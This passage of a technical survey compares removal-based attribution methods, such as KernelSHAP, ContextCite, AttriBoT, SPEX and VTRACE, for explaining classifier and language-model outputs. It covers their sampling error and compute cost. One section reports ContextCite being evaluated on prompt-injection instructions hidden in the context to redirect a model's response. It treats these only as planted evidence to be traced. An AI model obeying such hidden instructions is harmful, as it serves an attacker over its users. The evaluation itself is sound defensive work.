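In the earlier SOC example, "interesting" changed the output by −1.5, 2.8, 2.1 or 2.6, depending on the neighbour. If the language model suggests all four neighbours equally often, the true average is 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 1.75. With 20 samples, the typical error is 0.39, so one run might give 1.1 and the next 1.9. That is precise enough to show that the word's score is positive, but not to rank it against a word with a true score of 1.3. Reducing the error to 0.04 would take about 2,000 samples, or 80,000 passes for a 20-word sentence.

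SOC keeps the error down by using the same sampled neighbours with and without the phrase, so part of their influence cancels in the subtraction. With separate neighbours for the two runs, the error in this example would be 0.47.

OLM's companion measure, OLM-S, is the $\sigma$ in the formula, so the analyst can estimate the error without extra model runs. Outputs between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with OLM's 100 draws the typical error is at most 0.05.

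Models that generate text can add randomness of their own. If the analyst compares generated answers rather than probabilities, two runs on the same prompt may differ, and a word with no effect can get a nonzero score by chance. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines this problem for Shapley values, whose axioms assume that the same input always gives the same output. It shows that only some implementations keep the guarantees these axioms provide.

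### Different seeds, different words

A program's random draws depend on a starting number called the seed. Yang and colleagues tested how much the seed affects Shapley values for text. They explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews, and another's for 500 entailment examples, with five seeds each. They then measured how well the rankings from different seeds agreed:

| Method | Reviews, rank correlation | Reviews, tokens shared in top five | Entailment, rank correlation | Entailment, tokens shared in top five |
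|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 texts | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 texts | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 texts | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 texts | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

The three smaller KernelSHAP settings are all common in published work. With 200 altered texts, two explanations of the same review shared about one of their top five tokens. A developer who ran the method once could not tell that most of the highlighted words were there by chance.

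The rank correlation makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it also counts swaps between unimportant words. The overlap in the top five is closer to what a reader sees, and KernelSHAP with 8,000 texts was more stable than permutation sampling on both tasks by this measure. Yang and colleagues also warn against relying on the average squared difference between two sets of scores. For KernelSHAP with 25 texts on reviews, this difference rounded to 0.00 although the rankings were almost unrelated. When most scores are close to zero, they can change order completely without changing much in size.

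Longer texts had less stable rankings, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few words or short phrases often decide the label, and a random sample from a long text is less likely to include the right ones together. KernelSHAP also fits one coefficient per token, so 200 altered texts can't determine the coefficients for a 300-token review, no matter which texts the program chooses.

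### Predicting the scores instead

The most reliable setting for reviews took 184 seconds per text, which is far too slow for routine use. Yang and colleagues therefore trained another BERT model to read a text and predict the Shapley value of every token in one pass. They trained it on scores from permutation sampling with 25 orderings and measured its accuracy against scores computed the same way.

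The predictor takes less than 50 milliseconds per text. The claimed speedup of up to 60 times is relative to KernelSHAP with 200 altered texts, the setting whose rankings depended so heavily on the seed. These are the rank correlations with the reference scores:

| Method | Reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 texts | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 texts | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 texts | 0.70 | 0.74 |
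| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |

With a single pass, the predictor came closer to the reference on reviews than KernelSHAP did with 2,000 passes. On entailment, it was only slightly better than KernelSHAP with 200. Entailment scores are probably harder to predict from past examples because a word's importance depends on the other sentence, whereas sentiment words tend to have similar effects in many reviews.

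Training the predictor on about 5,000 reviews was enough for good results, but scoring those reviews at 184 seconds each takes nearly 11 days on one graphics processor. Compared with running KernelSHAP at 2,000 passes, the predictor saves time only after about 27,500 reviews. Each new classifier also requires its own training scores. Training a predictor therefore makes sense for a company that explains every decision of one stable model, but it makes little sense for a researcher with a few hundred examples.

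Because the predictor never runs the classifier, it can miss an unusual reason for a particular prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting its scores with a few random orderings. On reviews, two orderings alone had a correlation of 0.52 with the reference, and combining them with the predictor raised it to 0.64. With five orderings, adding the predictor raised the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.71. The tests covered only BERT-based models, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, doesn't extend them to larger ones.

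### Getting more from each pass

Another approach keeps running the model but chooses the subsets of words more carefully. KernelSHAP often picks subsets that are almost empty or almost complete. In a 20-word sentence, about 30% of its random subsets have either one word or 19. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) instead chooses subsets according to their leverage scores, which measure how much each subset can influence the fitted surrogate. This amounts to picking a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random subset of that size. Subsets with one word or 19 then make up about 11% of the sample.

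Their method, Leverage SHAP, comes with a guarantee. For $n$ words, a number of passes that grows roughly as $n \log n$ is enough to make the surrogate nearly as good as one fitted to all $2^n$ subsets. With $\phi$ for the exact Shapley values, $\hat\phi$ for the estimates and $\epsilon$ for the excess error allowed in the fit, the scores then satisfy

$$\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \rVert^2 \le \epsilon\, \gamma\, \lVert \phi \rVert^2.$$

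The number $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best linear surrogate fits the model. It is zero if the words' effects are additive, and it grows as words interact. Negation and redundant evidence increase it, so the guarantee is weaker for text where Shapley values are most useful.

On eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of an optimised version of KernelSHAP. Paired sampling, which both methods use, reduced error even more. In paired sampling, whenever the program runs the model on a subset of the words, it also runs it on the complement, the words left out. This reduced Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more.

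Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, explain why pairing works so well. Their method adds interaction terms to the surrogate, then divides each interaction equally among its words to get Shapley values. They prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same scores as a surrogate that includes every two-word interaction, even though KernelSHAP fits no interaction terms.

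A linear surrogate can assign half of the interaction between "not" and "interesting" to each word. If both words are in the subset, the interaction affects the difference between the subset's output and the complement's, and the two halves add up to match it. If the words are on opposite sides, the interaction appears in neither output, and the two halves cancel in the subtraction. The surrogate can therefore match the differences perfectly when words interact only in pairs.

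The KernelSHAP formula that Yang and colleagues give draws each subset independently, without pairing, so some of the instability they found may come from this version of the method. Cutting the squared error by a factor of four has about the same effect as running four times as many passes. That would help, but probably not enough to make 200 passes reliable for a long review.

A more flexible surrogate can reduce the error further. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) fit decision trees, whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly, to the model's outputs. They use sampling only to estimate what the trees got wrong. The error still falls with the square root of the number of samples, but $\sigma$ now depends on the trees' mistakes rather than the full outputs. With 40 model runs per feature, the average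 squared error was 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. With few runs, the trees fit poorly and KernelSHAP did better. These tests also used tables rather than text.

The newest of these methods, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), chooses which subsets to try as it goes along. It fits a statistical model with uncertainty estimates, then runs the model being explained on the pair of subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. These calculations could take hours or days in an earlier version. ShapleyOG matches that version's accuracy and cuts the overhead by a factor of up to 1,634.

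Choosing subsets carefully takes time that the analyst could spend on more model runs. At equal total time, ShapleyOG beat the simpler estimators on average when one run took a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. A BERT run took only about 0.02 seconds in Yang and colleagues' setup, so careful selection makes more sense for a slower model and may not be worth the time for a classifier of that size.

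### Two kinds of error

All these estimators approximate the score that the method would give with unlimited computation. Even that exact score can be a poor description of what drives the model's output, and running more passes does not reduce that error.

These methods have limitations that remain even without sampling error. Plain occlusion has no sampling error because it involves no random draws, but it still misses redundant evidence such as "awful" and "terrible" in the same review. Input marginalisation over BERT's entire vocabulary would still give very predictable words scores near zero on the probability scale. Exact Shapley values computed with padding would still depend on how the classifier responds to sentence fragments.

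Reducing the sampling error helps when it is the larger of the two. To test faithfulness, Yang and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens and measured the fall in accuracy. KernelSHAP did better with 2,000 or 8,000 passes than with 200, as expected if the 200-pass scores were mostly noise. The trained predictor did better than KernelSHAP with 200 passes but worse than with 2,000, even on reviews, where its ranking was closer to the reference. One possible reason is that the correlation with the reference covers every token, while the test masks at most the top 20%.

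Running a method again with another seed is a quick check, but it detects only sampling error. Occlusion and the trained predictor return the same scores every time, so they pass this check even if those scores are unfaithful. If two seeds give different top words, more samples are worth drawing. If the seeds agree and the explanation still fails a test with planted evidence, the analyst needs a different replacement or a different method.

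## Large language models and long prompts

Unlike a classifier, which reads a sentence or a review and returns a label, a large language model may read a whole article and write a paragraph about it. A removal-based method therefore needs to remove larger units of input and measure something other than a label.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem context attribution. The context is the material that accompanies a question, such as an article or a set of search results. The units can be words, sentences, paragraphs or documents, though the paper mostly uses sentences. In one of its datasets, the articles average 166 sentences and the longest has 872.

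Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, so the altered input is less unusual than one with only part of a sentence removed. The deletion can still change what the neighbouring sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John.

The altered prompt would often lead the model to write a different answer, and comparing two free texts is difficult. The analyst therefore keeps the original response and measures how probable it is under the altered prompt. With $C$ for the context, $Q$ for the question and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response $R$, the quantity is

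$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_i \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

One forward pass gives every term in this sum because the response is already known. The occlusion score of sentence $s$ is $\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q)$. A single token can dominate this score. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of one token, such as a year, from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the others unchanged, the score is 4.5. To explain one statement in a long response, the analyst adds up only the terms for that statement and keeps the text before it in the model's input.

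These scores show which sentences caused the response, and a sentence can cause a response without supporting it. If the model misinterprets a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence should get a high score. A sentence that supports the response can score near zero if the model can produce the fact from its training alone. Faithful scores should behave this way, though it will confuse readers who expect them to work like citations.

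### ContextCite: deleting random halves of the context

Occlusion needs a pass for every sentence. ContextCite gets by with fewer passes by removing many sentences at once and fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability.
2. Run the model on what remains and calculate the probability $p$ of the original response.
3. Convert it to log-odds, $y$, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
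4. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from which sentences were present. Its weights are the scores.

With $v_{kj}$ equal to 1 if run $k$ kept sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, the fit minimises

$$\sum_k \Big(y_k - b - \sum_j w_j v_{kj}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 runs could not determine the weights of 98 sentences. The number of runs needed with the penalty grows roughly as $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter, so going from 100 sentences to 1,000 takes about 50% more runs if $k$ stays the same.

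In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained a model's answer about the weather in Antarctica, which was based on an article with 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the answer. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The surrogate fitted well after 32 runs.

They also checked whether so few sentences usually matter. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two, and often found only a handful. But this check removes one sentence at a time, so it would miss a fact that appears in several places.

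The random deletions handle such redundancy better than occlusion, at least when there are few copies. Suppose that two sentences state the same date, and that the log-odds of the response are 3 if either is present and −3 if both are missing. Occlusion gives each sentence a score of 0. A linear model fitted to all four cases, without the penalty, gives each a weight of 3, because adding one sentence raises the log-odds by 6 when the other is missing and by 0 when it isn't. With five copies, the other four are all missing in only one case out of 16, so the weight falls to 0.38, and the penalty may reduce it to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the method to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest holding a few runs out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict them.

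### How well ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. They measured how far the log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also removed random sets of sentences, predicted each resulting probability by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities.

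With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion, attention weights, gradient norms and a measure of text similarity. Attention weights came close to ContextCite with Llama but did badly with Phi-3. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than a version that used KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few runs.

Both tests are partly circular, as removal tests usually are. Random removal favours ContextCite, and removing only the top sentence favours occlusion.

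Planted evidence gives a more independent check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that changed the model's response, a technique known as prompt injection, and looked at whether the hidden instruction got the highest score:

| Model | Type of instruction | Ranked first | Ranked in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Found by automated search | 85% | 85% |
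| Llama-3-8B | Found by automated search | 98.9% | 100% |

The results are good, but the paper's claim of more than 95% for both types of instruction holds only for Llama. The Phi-3 tests had about 20 cases each. An instruction that takes over the whole response is also probably easier to find than a fact that contributes to one clause.

One of ContextCite's apparent failures was probably a correct attribution. Phi-3 refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation, not to the planted text. Phi-3 also refused when the planted text was absent, so the sentence about the protester was a plausible cause of the refusal.

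On a reading task, scores for individual words predicted the effect of random removals less accurately than sentence scores did on other tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement depends on more individual words than it does sentences, and because words interact more strongly than sentences do.

Explaining the response takes an estimated 32 times as much compute as generating it. The model runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, and the same runs can explain every statement in the response.

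### AttriBoT: making occlusion cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep occlusion and look for cheaper ways to approximate its scores. They start by counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and each token. If the model has $P$ parameters and the context has $|C|$ sentences of $T$ tokens, each altered context has $T(|C|-1)$ tokens, and there are $|C|$ of them. The total is

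$$2PT|C|(|C|-1).$$

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 sentences of 25 tokens, this is

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 25 \times 100 \times 99 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, 99 times as many as reading the full context once. The total grows with the square of the context's length, because a longer context means both more passes and longer ones. Doubling the number of sentences makes occlusion about four times as expensive.

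**Reusing computation.** A model that writes from left to right processes each token using only the tokens before it. Deleting the 60th sentence therefore changes nothing in the model's computations for the first 59, and a program can store those results (the "keys" and "values" that attention uses) and reuse them. Over all the deletions, the program has to process only

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}(|C|-i) = \frac{|C|(|C|-1)}{2}$$

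sentences, which is half as many. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 rather than 2. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. ContextCite would gain almost nothing from this, because when each sentence has an even chance of deletion, an altered context matches the original for only about one sentence before the first gap.

The program first scores whole paragraphs by removing them, keeps those with the highest scores (perhaps two of ten), and then scores the sentences in this shortened context. This shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 70B on questions that require several documents, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

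After the large model writes the response, a smaller model from the same family can calculate how the response's probability changes. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 8.75 times fewer operations than a 70-billion-parameter one. On the same questions, its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's, and a 1-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of 0.88. The small model's score for a sentence may be too high if it needs that sentence for a fact that the large model can produce without it.

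**Pruning** uses the small model to score every sentence and the large model to rescore only the best candidates. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those the large model scored unusually high.

The shortcuts can be combined. In the example with 100 sentences, a program could group the sentences into 20 paragraphs of five, keep four paragraphs, reuse computation and run a 1-billion-parameter model. This would take about 600 times fewer operations than exact occlusion. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of more than 300 times, which made computing an explanation about 30 times faster than generating the response.

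### What "faithful" means in this comparison

Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT is more faithful than earlier methods, meaning that its scores are closer to the large model's exact occlusion scores. They calculated the exact scores for about 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering datasets, used a statistical test to pick out the sentences with unusually high scores, and measured how near the top each method ranked them. Across a wide range of running times, AttriBoT got closer to the exact scores than attention, gradient norms, text similarity or ContextCite for the same amount of computation.

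This is strong evidence that AttriBoT approximates occlusion well, but not that occlusion describes the model correctly. Exact occlusion misses redundant evidence, so an approximation has to miss it too to count as faithful. In the earlier example with two copies of a date, ContextCite's weights of 3 would count as errors. Its lower accuracy in this comparison is therefore not evidence that it describes the model less well.

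Removing paragraphs first doesn't solve the problem either. If both copies are in one paragraph, removing it has a large effect, so the program keeps it, but the sentence scores in the next step are again near zero. If they are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph has little effect, and the program may discard both.

Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. A version 300 times faster than exact occlusion lost only 10% of its accuracy on this measure. The faster version is useful for finding relevant passages, although this comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

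### SPEX: searching for interactions

ContextCite and AttriBoT give each sentence one score, so they can't show when two passages matter only together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words mark "never" and "fails" as positive, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair.

A prompt with 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and far more larger groups, so a program can't test them all. SPEX instead describes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible group of words, and assumes that nearly all the terms are close to zero. With $m$ for the set of words present, the output is

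$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{|m \cap k|} F(k).$$

This formula is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or missing. Each group $k$ of words has a coefficient $F(k)$. The formula adds $F(k)$ if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd.

The four coefficients in the "not interesting" example are −0.125 for the empty group, −0.125 for "interesting", 1.125 for "not" and −0.875 for the pair. With both words present, the formula subtracts the two single-word coefficients and adds the other two, which gives −0.125 + 0.125 − 1.125 − 0.875 = −2, the correct score. Linear surrogates such as LIME and ContextCite can't represent the pair's coefficient.

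To find the large coefficients, SPEX plans its deletions in advance. It runs the model on structured sets of altered inputs, which sort the coefficients into a few hundred bins and give only the sum in each bin. If one large coefficient dominates a bin, SPEX can identify its group of words by repeating the runs with a chosen set of words switched between present and missing. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched words, so each repeat shows whether that number is odd or even. SPEX chooses which words to switch with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communications, so it can still identify the group when some of these results are wrong. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the bins and searches again.

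The number of runs is roughly $3 \times 2^b \times 5 \log_2 n$ for $n$ words, where $b$ sets the number of bins. Kang and colleagues mostly used $b = 8$. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which compares predicted and actual outputs for 10,000 new random deletions. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

| Input | Runs | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
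| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16,128–21,504 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 27,648–31,488 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions on several documents, 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX is clearly better than LIME at every length, but a simpler method can match it on medium-sized inputs. On questions with 32 to 63 sentences, a surrogate that included every pair reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX. SPEX's advantage is that it still works when there are too many groups to list.

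KernelSHAP's negative values are a less serious failure than they appear, because its scores are designed to divide a total among parts of the input, not to predict new outputs. The test deletes about half the words at random, so it measures how well a method describes the model on text with that much missing. A surrogate could do well on the test and still be wrong about small changes to the original review.

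Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a commercial model. They changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people and there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX showed that the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" together pushed the model towards that answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but Kang and colleagues didn't test it by rewording the puzzle to avoid those words.

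### ProxySPEX: fewer runs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a very large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming that a large group matters only if smaller groups inside it matter. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When they dropped one member from one of the strongest groups, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

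Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX deletes random sets of words, fits a large collection of small trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients are enough to preserve the accuracy.

The number of runs is $\alpha n \log_2 n$, and Butler and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 8. For 100 sentences, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. They report that ProxySPEX needs about ten times fewer runs than SPEX for the same accuracy, and that it is roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear surrogate. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the total speedup over SPEX was only about three times for a small sentiment classifier and five times for a larger model of images and text. The speedup should grow as each run takes longer.

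The trees did poorly on artificial data in which groups of five features mattered but the smaller groups inside them did not. An analyst can detect this failure by checking $R^2$ on new deletions, since a poor fit means the groups may be wrong.

The next table compares the methods on the earlier example of 100 sentences with 25 tokens each and a 70-billion-parameter model. It assumes that random deletions remove half the text, and it leaves out the question, the response and the time to fit a surrogate:

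| Method | Runs | Operations | Equivalent full readings of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a 1-billion-parameter model, paragraphs first, reusing computation | 40 | 5.7 × 10¹³ | 0.2 |
| Occlusion with an 8-billion-parameter model | 100 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 11 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 16 |
| Occlusion, paragraphs first | 40 | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ | 23 |
| Occlusion, reusing computation | 100 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 50 |
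| Exact occlusion | 100 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 99 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,329 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 665 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 15,744 |

Even the version of ProxySPEX that uses the least computation uses almost seven times as much as exact occlusion here. That may be worthwhile for investigating one important failure, but not for explaining every answer. The language models in the ProxySPEX experiments were also fairly small. The question-answering model had 8 billion parameters according to the paper's main text and 3 billion according to its appendix.

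### Tracing influence through the model's reasoning

Like ReAGent, these methods miss the prompt's influence through earlier generated text when a model reasons in several steps. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response says someone was born in 1990 and is 34 years old. Removing the year of birth from the context hardly affects the age, because the response already contains the year.

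Walker and Ewetz deal with this by building an attribution graph. They use an existing method to score how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, including earlier parts of the response. They replace negative scores with zero and scale the rest so that each generated unit's scores add up to one. With $A$ for the table of scaled scores, the total influence along all paths is

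$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains direct influence, $A^2$ contains influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The sum ends because text can only influence what comes after it.

Suppose a prompt gives a woman's year of birth and the current year. The model first repeats the year of birth, then gives her age. These are invented scores:

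| | Year of birth in prompt | Current year in prompt | Model's first statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first statement | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Her age | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The current year has three times as much direct influence on the age as the year of birth does. The graph adds the influence that passes through the first statement, so the year of birth gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the current year gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36. These totals describe the calculation much better than direct influence alone.

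Walker and Ewetz report an average improvement of up to 40% from this step, and a maximum of 134%. Both the size of the gain and the quality of the result depend on the method that supplies the scores, since the graph only combines existing scores.

The scaling has two drawbacks. The method drops negative values, so a passage that made the answer less likely gets no score. Walker and Ewetz drop these values because they can cancel out or become unstable as they pass through the graph. The scores for the prompt must also add up to one. If the model had learned the year of birth in training and did not use the prompt, the graph would still divide the full credit among the prompt's sentences. In that case ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero, which is more informative.

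### Following one path or all of them

FlashTrace (Pan and colleagues, 2026) also follows influence back through generated tokens. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it does so for a limited number of steps. The paper studies models that read images as well as text, and its method, VTRACE, adds up all the paths with nearly the same formula as the attribution graph.

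In one of their examples, a model identified a person in a photograph partly from an officer's cap. Among 176 pieces of the image, the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path through the model's reasoning, and second when all the paths were added up. The cap had influenced many words of the reasoning a little, and no single path carried much of the effect.

They compared the methods by the areas under deletion and insertion curves for the probability of the original response. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on one of six datasets:

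| Method | Image and text, insertion (higher is better) | Image and text, deletion (lower is better) | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.371 | 0.325 | 0.505 | 0.458 |
| HETA | 0.489 | 0.245 | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 | 0.555 | 0.394 |
| VTRACE | 0.581 | 0.180 | 0.600 | 0.352 |

VTRACE ranks first in this comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who developed it. FlashTrace clearly beats ReAGent and HETA, neither of which traces influence through the reasoning. HETA was far ahead of ReAGent in tests by HETA's developers, but here it is slightly behind ReAGent on images alone. ReAGent is the only one of the four methods that relies entirely on replacing tokens, and it does badly when it has to rank image and text tokens together. Because ReAGent was designed for text, this result is weak evidence of how removal-based methods perform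 on ordinary prompts.

### Resampling the reasoning

The methods so far keep the response fixed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) instead resamples sentences of the model's reasoning. The model restarts from where a sentence began, writes a new sentence and continues to a final answer. If the answers change much more often when the sentence is different, the sentence mattered. This method includes the effect the sentence has through the text that follows it, and every altered text is one the model would naturally write.

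Sampling continuations from each sentence of a model's reasoning takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate text instead of only reading it. Suppose the reasoning has 50 sentences and the analyst samples 100 continuations for each. The 5,000 continuations average about half the length of the full reasoning, so the model generates about as much text as in 2,500 complete responses. Even with 100 continuations per sentence, the estimated share that reach a given answer can have a standard error of 0.05.

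Resampling can have the same problem as input marginalisation. When the model is almost certain to express the same idea again, the new continuations contain that idea and the original sentence gets a low score, however much the answer depends on it. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing only continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning, but there may be few of these if the sentence is very predictable.

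### What access each method needs

Someone who runs an open model can use any of these methods. Someone who reaches a model through a company's interface has fewer options:

| Method | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, ContextCite, SPEX, ProxySPEX | The probability of a chosen response under an altered prompt |
| AttriBoT's reuse of computation | The same probabilities and control over the model's stored keys and values |
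| AttriBoT's smaller models | The large model's response and probabilities from a smaller model |
| Attribution graphs | Whatever the underlying method needs |
| Gradient norms, HETA, VTRACE | Gradients, attention weights or other internal values |
| Resampling the reasoning | The reasoning text and a way to restart the model partway through it |

Many commercial interfaces expose neither probabilities nor internal values. Even an interface that gives the probabilities of the tokens the model writes may not be enough, because most of these methods need the probability of a response that the analyst supplies. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem with GPT-4o mini by asking for a one-word answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False".

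An analyst who sees only the model's text output can send each altered prompt many times and count how often the answer stays the same. Testing 100 sentences with 100 answers each takes 10,000 responses, and the method works only for questions with short answers that are easy to compare. For longer answers, the analyst could measure how similar each new answer is to the original, but the scores then also depend on the similarity measure.

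A cheaper option is to score the closed model's response with an open model, much as AttriBoT uses smaller models to score a larger model's response. However, Liu and colleagues tested this substitution only within the Llama and Qwen families, where the small and large models have similar designs and training. The correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 may not hold for two models from different companies, and the analyst can't easily check this without probabilities from the closed model.
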